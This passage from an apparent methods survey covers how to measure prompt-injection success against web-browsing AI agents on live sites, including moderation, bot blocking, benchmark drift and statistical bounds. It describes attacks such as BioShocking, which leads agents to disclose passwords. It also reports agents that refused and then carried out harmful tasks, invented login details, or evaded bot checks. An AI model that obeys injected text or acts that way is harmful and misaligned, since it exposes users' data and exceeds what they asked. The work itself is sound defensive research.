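*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) provides a third count. It describes an agent built for a contest on WebRetriever, a 2026 benchmark of information-finding tasks. Han sorted the benchmark's 100 public tasks by the agent's best result on each. For 13 tasks, the reference answer no longer matched the site or relied on a different definition, such as a gas's warming effect over 100 years instead of 20. Differences in definition may have existed from the start. Another 16 sites were unreachable from Han's network but may have worked from elsewhere. The categories are approximate and overlap, so these counts don't show that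 29% of the tasks had expired.

| Check | Tasks | What counted | Share | Time since the tasks were new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, first check | 780, none with specific dates | Task no longer possible | 12% | About 1 year |
| Pan and colleagues, later check | 542, all recently verified | Task no longer possible | 1.3% | 3 months |
| Pan and colleagues, later check | The same 542 | Recorded route changed | 2.0% | 3 months |
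| Xue and colleagues | 650, chosen at random | Task invalid or recorded route outdated | 47% | Not stated, probably under 2 years |
| Han | 100 | Answer outdated or defined differently | 13% | Not stated |
| Han | The same 100 | Site unreachable from one network | 16% | Not stated |

These figures cannot be plotted on one curve. That would require checking the same tasks on several dates, from the same location and with the same definition of "expired".

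Repeating a test from another country can produce different results that look like drift. Pan and colleagues ran the same GPT-3.5 agent in the same browser, and it completed 16.5% of their test tasks when run from the United States and 8.65% when run from the United Kingdom.

How quickly a test goes out of date also depends on the type of task. A question about a flight on a certain day is useless once that day has passed, while a search for an encyclopedia article may work for years. *Fara-7B* (2025), a paper on a small browser agent, introduced 609 tasks, including some about flights, hotels and event tickets. The tasks were designed to stay valid at least until the end of November 2025, the month the paper came out.

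### Repairs to WebVoyager

Researchers usually repair an old task set rather than abandon it. WebVoyager's creators have not kept it up to date, so each team has repaired it separately. Pham-Dinh and colleagues cut its 643 tasks to 536 in three steps:

1. They removed 48 tasks that earlier teams, including the makers of Fara-7B, had treated as impossible.
2. They removed the 43 remaining tasks on Cambridge Dictionary, which blocked their network.
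3. They removed 16 tasks that they had run with the original wording from 2023 and 2024, after finding that Fara-7B's version had updated it.

They also moved the dates in 64 hotel and flight tasks forward by three years. They replaced the language model that judged whether the agent had succeeded, because the original was no longer available.

Removing tasks changes an agent's score even if nothing else changes. One of their agents completed 60.3% of the full set (about 388 of 643 tasks) and 69.2% of the trimmed set (about 371 of 536). Its score rose by nearly nine points even though it completed 17 fewer tasks. Anyone comparing an old score on the full set with a new score on the trimmed set could mistake this for progress. The 17 lost successes also suggest that some of the removed tasks were still possible, unless the judge had wrongly marked them as completed.

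Teams disagree about which tasks are impossible. Zunic, in *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, reports removing 55. Skyvern, another agent company, removed only eight, including one to find out when Apple would release its Vision Pro headset, which was already on sale. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) compared these and other repairs in *Emergence WebVoyager*. They found that many of the 55 tasks were difficult but possible, and that Skyvern had made some of its remaining tasks easier. For example, one task had required a cookie recipe with a five-star rating, and Skyvern lowered the requirement to 4.5 stars.

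Changing the dates is necessary but also affects how hard the task is. Akkil and colleagues point out that an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month, so a date further ahead takes more steps. The new dates may also fall on different days of the week, which can affect hotel availability and prices. A stay from January 1 to 4 began on a Monday in 2024 but begins on a Friday in 2027.

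| Team | Tasks removed | Change to dates |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use (Zunic) | 55 | Moved forward one year |
| Skyvern | 8 | Moved forward, with answers updated |
| *Fara-7B* | About 48 | About 50 tasks given new dates |
| Pham-Dinh and colleagues | 107 | 64 tasks moved forward three years |
| Akkil and colleagues | Rebuilt as a set of 535 | Set relative to the day of the run |

Akkil and colleagues' method always sets bookings about the same length of time after the test. In their example, the hotel stay always begins 20 days after the test. The number of calendar clicks should then stay roughly constant, although prices and vacancies will still vary.

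Changing the judge can shift scores as much as changing the task list. Fara-7B completed 73.5% of its repaired WebVoyager tasks according to an automated judge, but 62% when an outside company ran the agent on the same tasks and had people grade the results. An injection test needs no judge to confirm the theft when a stolen password appears in the attacker's log, but it still needs one to decide whether the agent also finished its user's task.

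Akkil and colleagues measured a score of 68.6% for OpenAI's Operator, whereas OpenAI had reported 87%. But Akkil's team had replaced many easy tasks, counted an answer as a failure if the agent found it on the wrong site, and had people grade every run. With so many changes at once, the lower score is weak evidence that Operator had become worse or that the websites had become harder to use.

In an injection test, the same repairs would also change the share of runs that count as exposures. Removing a site that blocks the agent removes runs in which the agent could not have read the injection. This moves the raw success rate closer to the per-exposure rate, even though the agent and the attack have not changed.

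### What a redesign does to an agent

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) argues that researchers cannot study the effect of redesigns on the live web, because real sites change slowly, unpredictably and outside anyone's control. A result from Pan and colleagues illustrates the problem. MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web's saved pages, chose the right action in 44.3% of steps on such pages, and GPT-4 did so in 28.4%. On live sites a year later, MindAct reached only 25.5% of the key steps, and GPT-4 reached 41.1%. New page designs may explain the reversal, but the scoring method also changed, and the comparison covered only 40 tasks.

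Ishmam and Marino built replicas of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs based on different periods of web history. Some of the oldest pages have the search box at the bottom, while the modern shop has pop-up advertisements. The underlying data and the 231 tasks are the same in every design, so any difference in success comes from the design or from chance.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. Design 1 is the oldest, design 5 imitates the current web, and design 6 is a plain, minimal version. A labelled screenshot has a mark on each item the agent can click.

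| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, reading page code | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, labelled screenshots | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, reading text, no extra training | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on design 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on designs 1–5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
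| People | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 |

The first two rows use the same model. Its success varied by 7.4 points between designs when it read the page code and by 18.8 points when it worked from labelled screenshots. Ishmam and Marino suggest that the pages' appearance changed more than their code. The text-reading model trained only on design 1 still did progressively worse up to design 5, while the one trained on five designs coped well with the sixth, which it had never seen.

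None of these tasks involved an injection, but an agent that gets lost on a redesigned site is less likely to reach the planted text. A redesign may therefore affect a repeated injection test more when the agent works from screenshots than when it works from text. The effect would probably differ in size, because the models in this study were small and failed most tasks on every design, and the designs span the history of the web. A routine redesign between two tests a year apart would usually be much milder, and larger models may adapt better.

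### When the agent changes

The makers of commercial agents fix reported attacks, often before the public hears of them. On June 29, 2026, LayerX, a browser security company, published an attack called BioShocking. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* describes how a malicious website presents a puzzle game that rewards wrong answers, which leads the agent to treat the normal rules as suspended. The last stage sends the agent to a code repository to copy and disclose sensitive information such as passwords. The attack worked on all six products LayerX tested.

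LayerX had told the companies months earlier. eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* gives the dates of these reports and the outcomes that LayerX listed.

| Product | Reported to its maker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | October 30, 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet | October 20, 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| Fellou, Genspark Browser and Sigma Browser | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Claude extension for Chrome | January 26, 2026 | Patch failed |

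A researcher who tried the published attack on Atlas after the fix would probably have failed, and might have concluded that the attack had never worked. Nobody can now test the attack, because OpenAI has shut Atlas down. The listing has no date for OpenAI's fix, so it is hard to tell which other tests of Atlas came before it. A company's announcement of a fix doesn't prove that an attack has stopped working, as the failed patch for the Claude extension showed.

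Comet also changed, in response to a different report. In 2025, Zenity told Perplexity about flaws that let an attacker take over a user's password manager, among other things. According to CyberScoop, a fix followed in February 2026. Comet may therefore have had different protections in a January 2026 test than in a March 2026 test. A fix may also block only the reported version of an attack, so a reworded version might still work even if the original fails.

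An agent can change a lot even if its language model stays the same. Han entered the WebRetriever contest four times between August 29 and September 2, 2026, with the same model each time, and the score rose from 31.0 to 57.0 out of 100. Han attributes the rise to changes in the harness, apart from some normal variation between runs. For instance, the first entry ran out of time after 79 of the 100 tasks, and the last could click inside embedded frames, where clicks previously had no effect. A similar update to a commercial agent could raise an attack's success rate, because an agent that already tried to follow the injection could now succeed.

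When both the agent and the site have changed, the two results alone cannot separate the causes. Write s(agent, site) for the success rate of a given version of the agent on a given version of the site. The original test measures s(old, old), and the repetition measures s(new, new). The difference between them has two parts:

s(new, new) − s(old, old) = [s(new, new) − s(old, new)] + [s(old, new) − s(old, old)]

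The first bracket is the effect of changing the agent, and the second is the effect of changing the site. Both contain s(old, new), the success rate of the old agent on the new site. Researchers who use a downloadable model and their own harness can keep the old agent and measure this rate. Those who test a commercial product usually cannot, because the old version is unavailable once the company updates or withdraws the product.

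### When the task still works but the injection does not

An injection test can go out of date while the user's task still works. Suppose an agent has to compare three vacuum cleaners using a forum thread, and the injection is planted in a reply. If the forum moves replies to a separate tab and the opening post already lists the prices and features, the agent can complete the comparison without seeing the injection. No moderator has deleted the reply, and the researcher can still find it by clicking on the tab.

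The usual checks on a task set would miss layout changes that affect an injection test. Pan and colleagues replay recorded clicks and test whether the agent can still reach certain key steps. They prefer to identify those steps by web address, because addresses tend to survive changes in layout. That suits a test of ability, because an agent should not lose marks when a button has moved. In an injection test, however, a change in layout can determine whether the agent reads the planted text.

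Repairing an outdated task can also keep the agent from seeing the injection. If the researcher planted the injection in a review on one hotel's page and later moves the travel dates forward, that hotel may be fully booked on the new dates. The agent would then open other hotels' pages, and the user's task would work again without the agent ever seeing the injection.

The injection can also go out of date. The link in the vacuum cleaner reply may stop working, the button it mentions may have a new name, and a warning that prices changed "this week" is less believable a year later. The researcher can update the wording, but then the second test uses a different attack. A redesign can also make an injection easier to find, for example if a shop starts showing recent reviews at the top of each product page.

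The expiry rates for ordinary tasks are a poor estimate of how quickly injection tests expire. An outdated reference answer, as in some of Han's 13 cases, would not stop an attacker from hijacking the agent, although it would make it harder to judge whether the agent also completed the user's task. If a site hid the reply containing the injection, the test would be ruined, but the published expiry figures would not include it.

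## Do these factors make attacks look weaker or stronger than they are?

A success rate can be too low as an estimate of one thing and too high as an estimate of another, so researchers have to decide what they want it to estimate before they can say which way it is wrong. For example, if moderators delete half of the planted replies, the raw rate understates how readily the agent follows planted instructions it has read, but it may still be a fair estimate of how often a user's agent would be hijacked on that forum.

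### The agent's susceptibility or the user's risk

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, and that comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable. Otherwise, it is like ranking two medical treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other. The paper's examples are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. In one published comparison, the first method succeeded on 31% of harmful requests and the second on 89%, but the first had one try at each request and the second had 392. Even an attack with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

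The per-exposure rate is the natural figure for estimating an agent's own susceptibility from a live-web injection test. The raw rate is closer to the risk in the field, meaning the chance that an attacker hijacks an ordinary user's agent during a task.

Moderation and blocking protect users. A reply that a moderator deletes within an hour cannot harm anyone whose agent arrives later, and a page behind a CAPTCHA cannot hijack an agent that the CAPTCHA stops. Researchers can remove these protections by hosting the page themselves or by counting only the cases where an agent was exposed to the injection. If they then present the result as the risk to users, they will overstate it. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trains agents to resist injections, raises a similar objection to tests that let the attacker change the agent's surroundings at will. Such tests are useful for checking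 defences, but they give the attacker more power than a real one would have.

Moderation can make attacks look weaker than they are when one researcher tests only a few posts, because an attacker can keep posting. If each post has a 10% chance of lasting a week and moderators judge each one separately, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 posts will last that long. The chance would be lower if a filter began to recognize the wording or the forum suspended the account, since either could remove all 20 posts at once.

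An attacker can also choose where to post. In the web survey by Khodayari and colleagues, injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and became much more common beyond the top 100,000. Tests on famous websites may therefore involve stricter defences than agents meet where most injections are. An attacker can avoid moderators and bot gates altogether by using a page of their own, because they would not block the agents they want to hijack. (Site operators had placed most of the injections in that survey, although only 13 of the 15,387 tried to extract confidential information.)

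Moving to a private page has drawbacks for the attacker, though. The agent has to find the page, and the Reddit experiment by Li and colleagues tentatively suggests that it may be less willing to obey once it gets there. Strict moderation on large forums could therefore reduce the risk by pushing attackers onto pages that fewer agents visit, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Reusing one fixed attack text can also make attacks look weaker than they are. Live-web tests often do this because revising the text many times would mean posting many times on somebody else's site. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark without this constraint, tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the researchers revised each injection and tried again, up to 64 times in all, the success rate rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet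 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% for the other five agents.

Some of that rise could come from having more tries, the problem Chouldechova and colleagues describe. GPT-5.5 obeyed the original injections on 0.49% of tasks. At that rate, 64 tries with unrevised text would succeed on at most about 27% of tasks, so revision must account for much of the rise to 65.23%. Sonnet 5 started at 2.05%, and repetition alone could in principle have raised that to 73%, so its figures don't show whether revising the text helped. The distinction between repetition and revision matters less for real-world risk, because an attacker can do both. They can buy the same commercial agent, revise the text in private until it works, and post only the final version.

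A hijacking rate that looks tolerable to a user may still be high enough for an attacker who needs only one victim. If 6% of visits end in a hijacking and the visits are independent, that attacker has a 95% chance of getting a victim within 50 visits.

### A rate that halves while the agent stays the same

The figures in the next table are invented. A researcher runs the vacuum cleaner test 200 times, then repeats it months later with the same agent and the same planted reply. Between the two rounds, the forum tightens its moderation and bot blocking.

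| | First test | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| Runs attempted | 200 | 200 |
| Reply still posted | 160 | 100 |
| Agent also admitted | 120 | 60 |
| Agent also served the reply and read it | 96 | 48 |
| Attack succeeded | 24 | 12 |
| Raw success rate | 12% | 6% |
| Per-exposure success rate | 25% | 25% |

The raw rate halves because fewer runs gave the agent a chance to read the reply. The share of runs in which the reply was still up fell from 80% to 50%, and the share of those in which the forum admitted the agent fell from 75% to 60%. The first change multiplies the raw rate by 0.625 and the second by 0.8, which together halve it. Both times, the agent read the reply in 80% of the remaining runs and obeyed a quarter of the time. A reader who saw only the raw rate might wrongly conclude that the agent's maker had improved its defences.

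The forum's operator could fairly report that attacks of this kind now succeed half as often there, but the agent's maker could not claim any credit for the drop.

The per-exposure rate is less precise in the second test because it is based on half as many exposures. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 35% in the first test and from about 14% to 40% in the second. The agent's susceptibility could therefore have risen or fallen moderately without the difference being detectable in the data. Stricter defences on a website make the agent's own susceptibility harder to measure, even when the researcher correctly divides by the number of exposures.

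The same counts also allow intermediate rates, depending on which failures the researcher leaves out.

| Runs that the researcher counts | First test | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 12% | 6% |
| Only runs with the reply still posted | 15% | 12% |
| Only those in which the forum also admitted the agent | 20% | 20% |
| Only exposures | 25% | 25% |

Each of these rates is a correct answer to some question, but comparing reports that use different rows can be misleading. If the first team divided by all its runs and the second left out deleted posts, both would publish 12%, and the forum would seem not to have changed.

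### A ranking that blocking reverses

Comparisons between agents can mislead in the same way. In another invented example, a company tests two agents 200 times each on pages where only blocking can prevent exposure. Agent A runs in a browser that most sites accept, while agent B often triggers bot blocking.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs attempted | 200 | 200 |
| Runs admitted, all exposed | 180 | 90 |
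| Attacks succeeded | 36 | 27 |
| Raw success rate | 18% | 13.5% |
| Per-exposure success rate | 20% | 30% |

B looks safer by the raw rate, and A looks safer by the per-exposure rate. B was in fact hijacked less often, which matters to a user whose agent will face the same bot blocking as in the test. But B's users could suddenly lose that protection if its maker arranges for sites to admit it.

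To estimate how often B would obey if every site admitted it, the company has to assume something about the 110 runs that sites blocked. If it divides by exposures, it assumes B would have obeyed in 30% of those too. That may be wrong, because the sites that blocked B may have longer pages, different kinds of task or less persuasive injections.

A more cautious method is to calculate worst-case bounds. The lower bound treats every blocked run as one in which the attack would have failed, and the upper bound treats every blocked run as one in which it would have succeeded:

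lower bound = successes ÷ all runs

upper bound = (successes + blocked runs) ÷ all runs

For A, this gives a range from 36 ÷ 200 = 18% to (36 + 20) ÷ 200 = 28%. For B, the range is from 27 ÷ 200 = 13.5% to (27 + 110) ÷ 200 = 68.5%. B's range contains all of A's, so the test cannot establish which agent is more susceptible without further assumptions. Each range is as wide as the share of runs that sites blocked, 10% for A and 55% for B, so more runs would not narrow it if sites kept blocking the same share.

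The extremes are implausible, since an agent that obeyed in 30% of its other runs is unlikely to have obeyed in all 110 blocked runs. The company could assume instead that each agent would have obeyed in its blocked runs at between half and twice the rate in its other runs. A's range then shrinks to 19–22% and B's to 21.75–46.5%. These ranges barely overlap, so with a slightly stronger assumption the company could conclude that B is more susceptible. If the report states the assumption, readers can decide whether they agree with it.

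None of these bounds account for chance, which matters with such small numbers. If the two agents were equally susceptible, a gap as large as the one between 20% and 30% would still appear in about 7% of tests this size, and a gap as large as the one in raw rates would appear even more often.

### What zero successes prove

A test in which no attack succeeds sounds reassuring, but how reassuring it is depends on the number of exposures. If an agent obeys with probability p and the exposures are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n exposures is (1 − p) to the power n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with such a result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

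upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large

| Exposures, with no successes | 95% upper limit on the per-exposure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% |
| 20 | About 14% |
| 5 | About 45% |
| 0 | 100% |

(These limits are one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be slightly higher.)

Suppose a researcher reports no successful attacks in 100 runs, but the agent read the injection in only 20 of them. The attack's success rate across all runs on that site is then probably below 3%, but its success rate when the agent reads the injection could be as high as 14%. If a bot gate stopped all 100 runs, the researcher would still report no successful attacks, but the test would not have measured how the agent treats hostile text.

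The limits also hold only if each exposure is an independent trial. A hundred exposures to one reply in one thread show how the agent handles that reply, but they are much weaker evidence about a different reply on a different forum, and weaker still about an attacker who revises the text after every failure.

### How rates end up too high

Deleted posts and blocked agents lower the raw attack success rate, but correcting for them can raise it too far. The simplest correction is to drop the affected sites or posts. The remaining sites are less defended, so their success rate can overstate the rate on the web as a whole. A site that spends money on blocking bots may also moderate more strictly, and dropping it would then remove both protections from the average.

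The task scores of Pham-Dinh and colleagues, which involve no injections, give some idea of the size of the effect. Their removals never depended on whether an agent had succeeded, yet they raised one agent's WebVoyager score from 60.3% to 69.2%. The same agent's Online-Mind2Web score rose only from 25.7% to 26.1%.

The difference between the two makes sense once the change is written out:

rise in score = share of tasks removed × (score on tasks kept − score on tasks removed)

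The researchers removed 16.6% of the WebVoyager tasks. The agent scored 15.9% on those and 69.2% on the rest, so removing them raised its overall score by 8.9 points (0.166 times the gap of 53.3 points). On Online-Mind2Web, they removed only 20 tasks, or 6.7%. Judging from the percentages, the agent had completed about 4 of these (20%), which is not much worse than its score on the rest. Because both the share removed and the gap were small, its overall score rose by only 0.4 points.

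Blocking explains at most half of the rise on WebVoyager. Even if the agent had failed all 43 tasks that the researchers removed because of blocking, removing those alone would have raised the score by only 4.3 points.

In an injection test, dropping blocked sites would have a more predictable effect, because the dropped runs would contain no successes. If a fifth of all runs were blocked, dropping them would always multiply the raw success rate by 1.25.

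Readers often cannot tell whether a team has done this. Akkil and colleagues compared eleven published WebVoyager results and found that only three made clear how they treated CAPTCHAs. All three counted them as failures. Akkil and colleagues' own rules allow a person to step in when a CAPTCHA appears, and allow another try if an outside problem, such as a site outage, spoiled the run. These rules are fair when testing an agent's ability, but in an injection test they would produce more exposures than an unattended agent would get, and so a higher raw rate.

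Akkil and colleagues describe how the makers of Browser Use had software label each run as a success, a failure or unknown, then reviewed only the failures and unknowns by hand. Reviewers could therefore change failures to successes but could not correct runs wrongly recorded as successes. A security team that rechecked only its failed attacks would inflate its success rate in the same way.

False successes distort results especially when exposures are rare. Suppose that in the second test of the vacuum cleaner thread, with 48 exposures and 12 true successes in 200 runs, the judge wrongly records a success in 3% of the other 188 runs. That adds between five and six false successes and raises the raw rate from 6% to about 9%. Dividing all recorded successes by the 48 exposures then gives a per-exposure rate of 37%, when the true rate is 25%. Counting successes only within the exposed runs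 gives 27%. Judges can also be wrong more often about one agent than another, and even a judge that is equally accurate on both can distort the comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally vulnerable, at 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But the judge misses more successes than it falsely records for one system and does the opposite for the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

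Published results also tend to favor successful attacks. A researcher who finds that an attack works on a well-known browser can publish the result, but one whose test is stopped by a deleted comment and a CAPTCHA usually has nothing to publish. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts, and a single success is enough to make a demonstration video. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that such demonstrations are valuable as proof that a weakness exists. However, these demonstrations can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the failed attempts are missing.

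### Why dividing by exposures may not be enough

The per-exposure rate removes the effect of moderation and blocking only if they affect whether the agent reads the text but not what it does afterwards. There are some reasons to doubt that.

Obstacles may change how an agent behaves. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave an agent based on GPT-4o ten harmful requests, three times each, on mock-up websites and on the real sites they imitated. The requests came from the user, so this tested jailbreaks rather than injections. The published percentages correspond to the following counts.

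| Outcome | Mock-up sites, 30 runs | Real sites, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Refused and stopped | 16 | 3 |
| Refused at some point but also acted | 0 | 7 |
| Never refused | 14 | 20 |
| Completed the harmful task (included in the row above) | 10 | 1 |

Clear refusals fell from 53.3% on mock-up sites to 10% on real ones, yet counting only completed harm would make the agent look ten times safer on the real sites. Chiang and colleagues attribute the low completion rate there to real pages being harder to operate. They had suspected that an agent might be more lenient on a site it recognised as a mock-up, but that would predict more refusals on real sites.

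The seven runs in the second row matter most here. In them, the agent said it couldn't help, then changed its plan and carried on. Chiang and colleagues call this inconsistent rejection. They saw it mostly on real sites, usually after something had gone wrong, such as a login error or a button the agent couldn't find. This may happen because the agent starts to treat the failure as a problem to solve and loses track of why it refused.

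The evidence is thin, because ten requests to one model, repeated three times, are closer to ten observations than to thirty, and real sites differ from mock-ups in many ways besides the number of errors. Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent is more likely to obey an injection just after struggling with a bot gate. If it is, the per-exposure rate would depend on the site's defences. For example, if an agent obeys 20% of the injections it reads after a visit without obstacles and 35% of those it reads after an obstacle, and obstacles precede a fifth of its exposures, its per-exposure rate is 23%. If the site later adds checks, so that obstacles precede three-fifths of exposures, the rate rises to 29%, with no change to the agent or the attack.

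Agents react to obstacles in different ways. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), a study of how websites can recognise agents, reports how agents behaved when they could not get past a CAPTCHA. Claude's Chrome extension refused to solve one brand of CAPTCHA in 20 separate attempts. Skyvern sometimes reloaded the page repeatedly or made up login details to try to create an account that would let it in, and an agent that reacts this way is already doing things its user never asked for.

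A blocked agent may also move to another site. In one run from *ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, an agent was supposed to apply for a flat through the property site Zillow. It tried to get past a bot check by simulating touches and mouse clicks. When that failed, it opened a smaller rental site that had no check, but got no further than the search box. If the search had worked and the site had contained hostile listings, the agent could have read an injection. Blocking by large, well-moderated sites could therefore send some agents to sites with weaker moderation. A test that records only what happens on the original site would count this as a blocked run and miss the new risk.

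Moderation can also distort the per-exposure rate by changing which texts the agent reads. Suppose a researcher posts 100 blunt commands, which the agent would obey 40% of the time, and 100 believable stories, which it would obey 10% of the time. Moderators delete 80 of the commands and 20 of the stories. The agent reads the remaining 100 posts and obeys 16 of them, a per-exposure rate of 16%. On a replica, it would have read all 200 and obeyed 25%. If the stories worked better than the commands and still lasted longer, the live rate would be higher than the replica's. The direction of the distortion depends on whether moderators delete the more effective texts more or less often than the others.

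### When a failing agent looks like a resistant one

An agent may be exposed to an injection but unable to follow it. In the experiment by Khodayari and colleagues, compliance with injections in page code and complete server responses was low partly because some models could not handle the long inputs and produced no usable output. Those failures do not show that the models resisted the injections.

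These failures affected some models more than others. Small models followed the injection in 4.2% of all their runs and ended in an error in 16.2%. For closed models from commercial providers, the figures were 0.6% and 3.9%. Leaving out the errors raises the small models' injection rate to about 5.0% and barely changes the closed models' rate, so the small models still look worse. Worst-case bounds, which count either none or all of the errors as successful attacks, are less conclusive, at 4.2–20.4% for the small models and 0.6–4.5% for the closed ones. Because these ranges overlap slightly, the data alone do not rule out the reverse order, but it would require the unlikely assumption that nearly all of the closed models' errors and almost none of the small models' errors would have been successful attacks.

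In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction to the user and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German, so a warning also doesn't prove that the model resisted the attack.

*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) reports tests of five complete agents on 500 tasks each. The researchers built the test pages to contain deceptive requests, such as a survey asking for an identity card number. About 67% of the attacks succeeded, and the researchers sorted the 824 that failed by cause.

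| Cause of failure | Failed attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refused | 597 | 72.4% |
| Agent ran out of time after repeating useless actions | 73 | 8.9% |
| Agent's clicks or typing had no effect | 73 | 8.9% |
| Agent chose the wrong part of the page | 81 | 9.8% |

More than a quarter of the failures were thus due to a lack of competence. Refusals made up 85% of the failures for one agent and 63% for another, which often ran out of time. If both agents became more competent, the second would probably lose more of its apparent safety.

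The researchers next cloned pages from 26 real websites and added the attacks as pop-ups. The average success rate was 12.4% lower than on the simple pages. Agents went to other sites, clicked on the wrong thing, or crashed on characters such as the pound sign. When the researchers counted only successes and refusals, the success rate was above 70% for every agent, much as before. The clones ran on the researchers' own machines, so moderation and bot gates did not contribute to the drop. On live sites, these failures would add to the effects of both.

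Dividing by successes plus refusals, like dividing by exposures, assumes that agents that crashed would otherwise have obeyed as often as those that didn't crash, though they might have refused at the next step. This assumption makes little difference on the simple pages, where only 227 of the 2,500 runs had an unclear outcome and the worst-case bounds on the success rate are about 67% and 76%.

*WebTrap* (2026) gives every attacker's goal a simplified interface, so that an agent does not count as safe merely because it cannot operate the page. This measures the agent's willingness more cleanly, but the simplification probably overstates how often the attack would succeed on an ordinary cluttered site. *ANGLER* instead recorded partial progress, and found that agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases but completed the attacker's goal in only 17.1%. Some of the agents that stopped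 halfway may have recognised the attack, and others may have got lost. Until someone separates the two, it is unclear how much of the 35-point gap reflects resistance to the attack and how much reflects failures that will disappear as agents improve.

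## What would make a live-web injection test repeatable?

A later team can repeat the procedure of a live-web test, but not on exactly the same web. If both teams count how many runs pass each of the five steps, they can see where their results diverge. Researchers have to collect those counts during the test, because the thread and that version of the agent may be gone a week later.

The table lists the measures in roughly the order a researcher would take them. No published injection test seems to have combined them all.

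| When | Measure | Problem it addresses | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Fix exclusion and retry rules | Dropping runs to suit the result | Capability tests |
| Before the test | Run the agent on clean pages | False successes | Injection tests on controlled pages |
| Before each run | View the text from a logged-out browser | Moderation | Apparently not in injection tests |
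| During each run | Save what the agent received | Bot gates, page versions, unread text | Injection tests in simulated settings |
| During each run | Put a marker beside the injection | Unread text | A simulated injection test, and tests of AI search services |
| After each run | View the text again | Moderation during the run | Surveys of injections that other people planted |
| Across runs | Interleave the agents | Drift | Apparently not in injection tests; web measurement has simultaneous visits |
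| In the report | Give dates, set-up and counts | Later teams guessing at causes | Patchily, in every field |

### Before the first run

Exclusion rules should be set before anyone sees the results, because a researcher who has seen them can nearly always find a reason to drop an awkward run. In their capability tests, Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed tasks based only on the website or the task's text, regardless of whether an agent had solved them, and the same rule would suit injection tests. They found outdated tasks by comparing wordings, and when a site blocked them, they removed the whole site rather than individual runs. They then used the same trimmed task sets for all the agents they compared.

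Suppose two agents each fall for 20 of 100 attacks. If the researcher looks through one agent's failed attacks and discards 20 that seem to involve site trouble, that agent's rate rises to 25% while the other's stays at 20%. A rule that removes the same sites for both agents prevents this.

Under this rule, someone still has to decide which sites count as blocked. Pham-Dinh and colleagues decided from two full runs of their own agents, so their list partly reflects how those agents behaved. For an injection test, it would be safer to make the list from pilot runs before planting any injections, then freeze it. A site that starts blocking agents after that would stay in the test, and its blocked runs would be included in the results.

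Some exclusions that are reasonable in a capability test would spoil an injection test. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several live websites, began with 139 sites and kept 108 after dropping those that block automated visitors or require a login. This was meant to avoid penalizing agents for sites they couldn't enter. But many sites where strangers can write to each other require a login, so an injection test with the same rule would miss much of the risk.

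A repeatable test also needs a rule for retries. In the contest that Han entered, teams could repeat a single failed step, such as a call to the language model, but could not restart a task. If the browser disconnected, the task counted as a failure. That rule is strict but fair in a contest. In an injection test, a disconnected run should count as unclear, not as a failed attack.

Runs on clean pages show how often the agent does what the attacker wants without any injection. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data after reading a web page, reports 120 such runs, none of which contacted the attacker's server. With no contacts in 120 independent runs, the true false-positive rate is probably below about 2.5%. Testers would need many more clean runs for a goal that agents sometimes pursue without an injection.

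Clean runs also show which pages the agent visits. *WebTrap* reports an encounter rate for each page on its simulated sites, which is the share of clean runs that visit the page. A researcher could use the same measure to choose a thread for the injection. Choosing the most visited thread gives the attacker's best case, though, and the researcher should say so when reporting the results.

### Around each run

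Shortly before each run, the researcher opens the thread in a separate browser, signed out of every account, and confirms that the reply is visible. This detects deletions and shadow bans but doesn't establish that the agent will get the same version, which the paired browsers described earlier are used to check.

The check is also an extra visit, so running it from the agent's own network address adds to the traffic that may trigger bot blocking. Running it from another country may return a different page. A second address of the same kind in the same city is probably the best compromise.

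During the run, the researcher saves the page that reached the browser, the text or screenshot that went into the model, and any gate that appeared. The model's input must be saved as well as the page because an injection can disappear or change when software converts the page for the model. *BrowseSafe++* therefore checks that each injection is still present in the page's Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), accessibility tree and screenshot.

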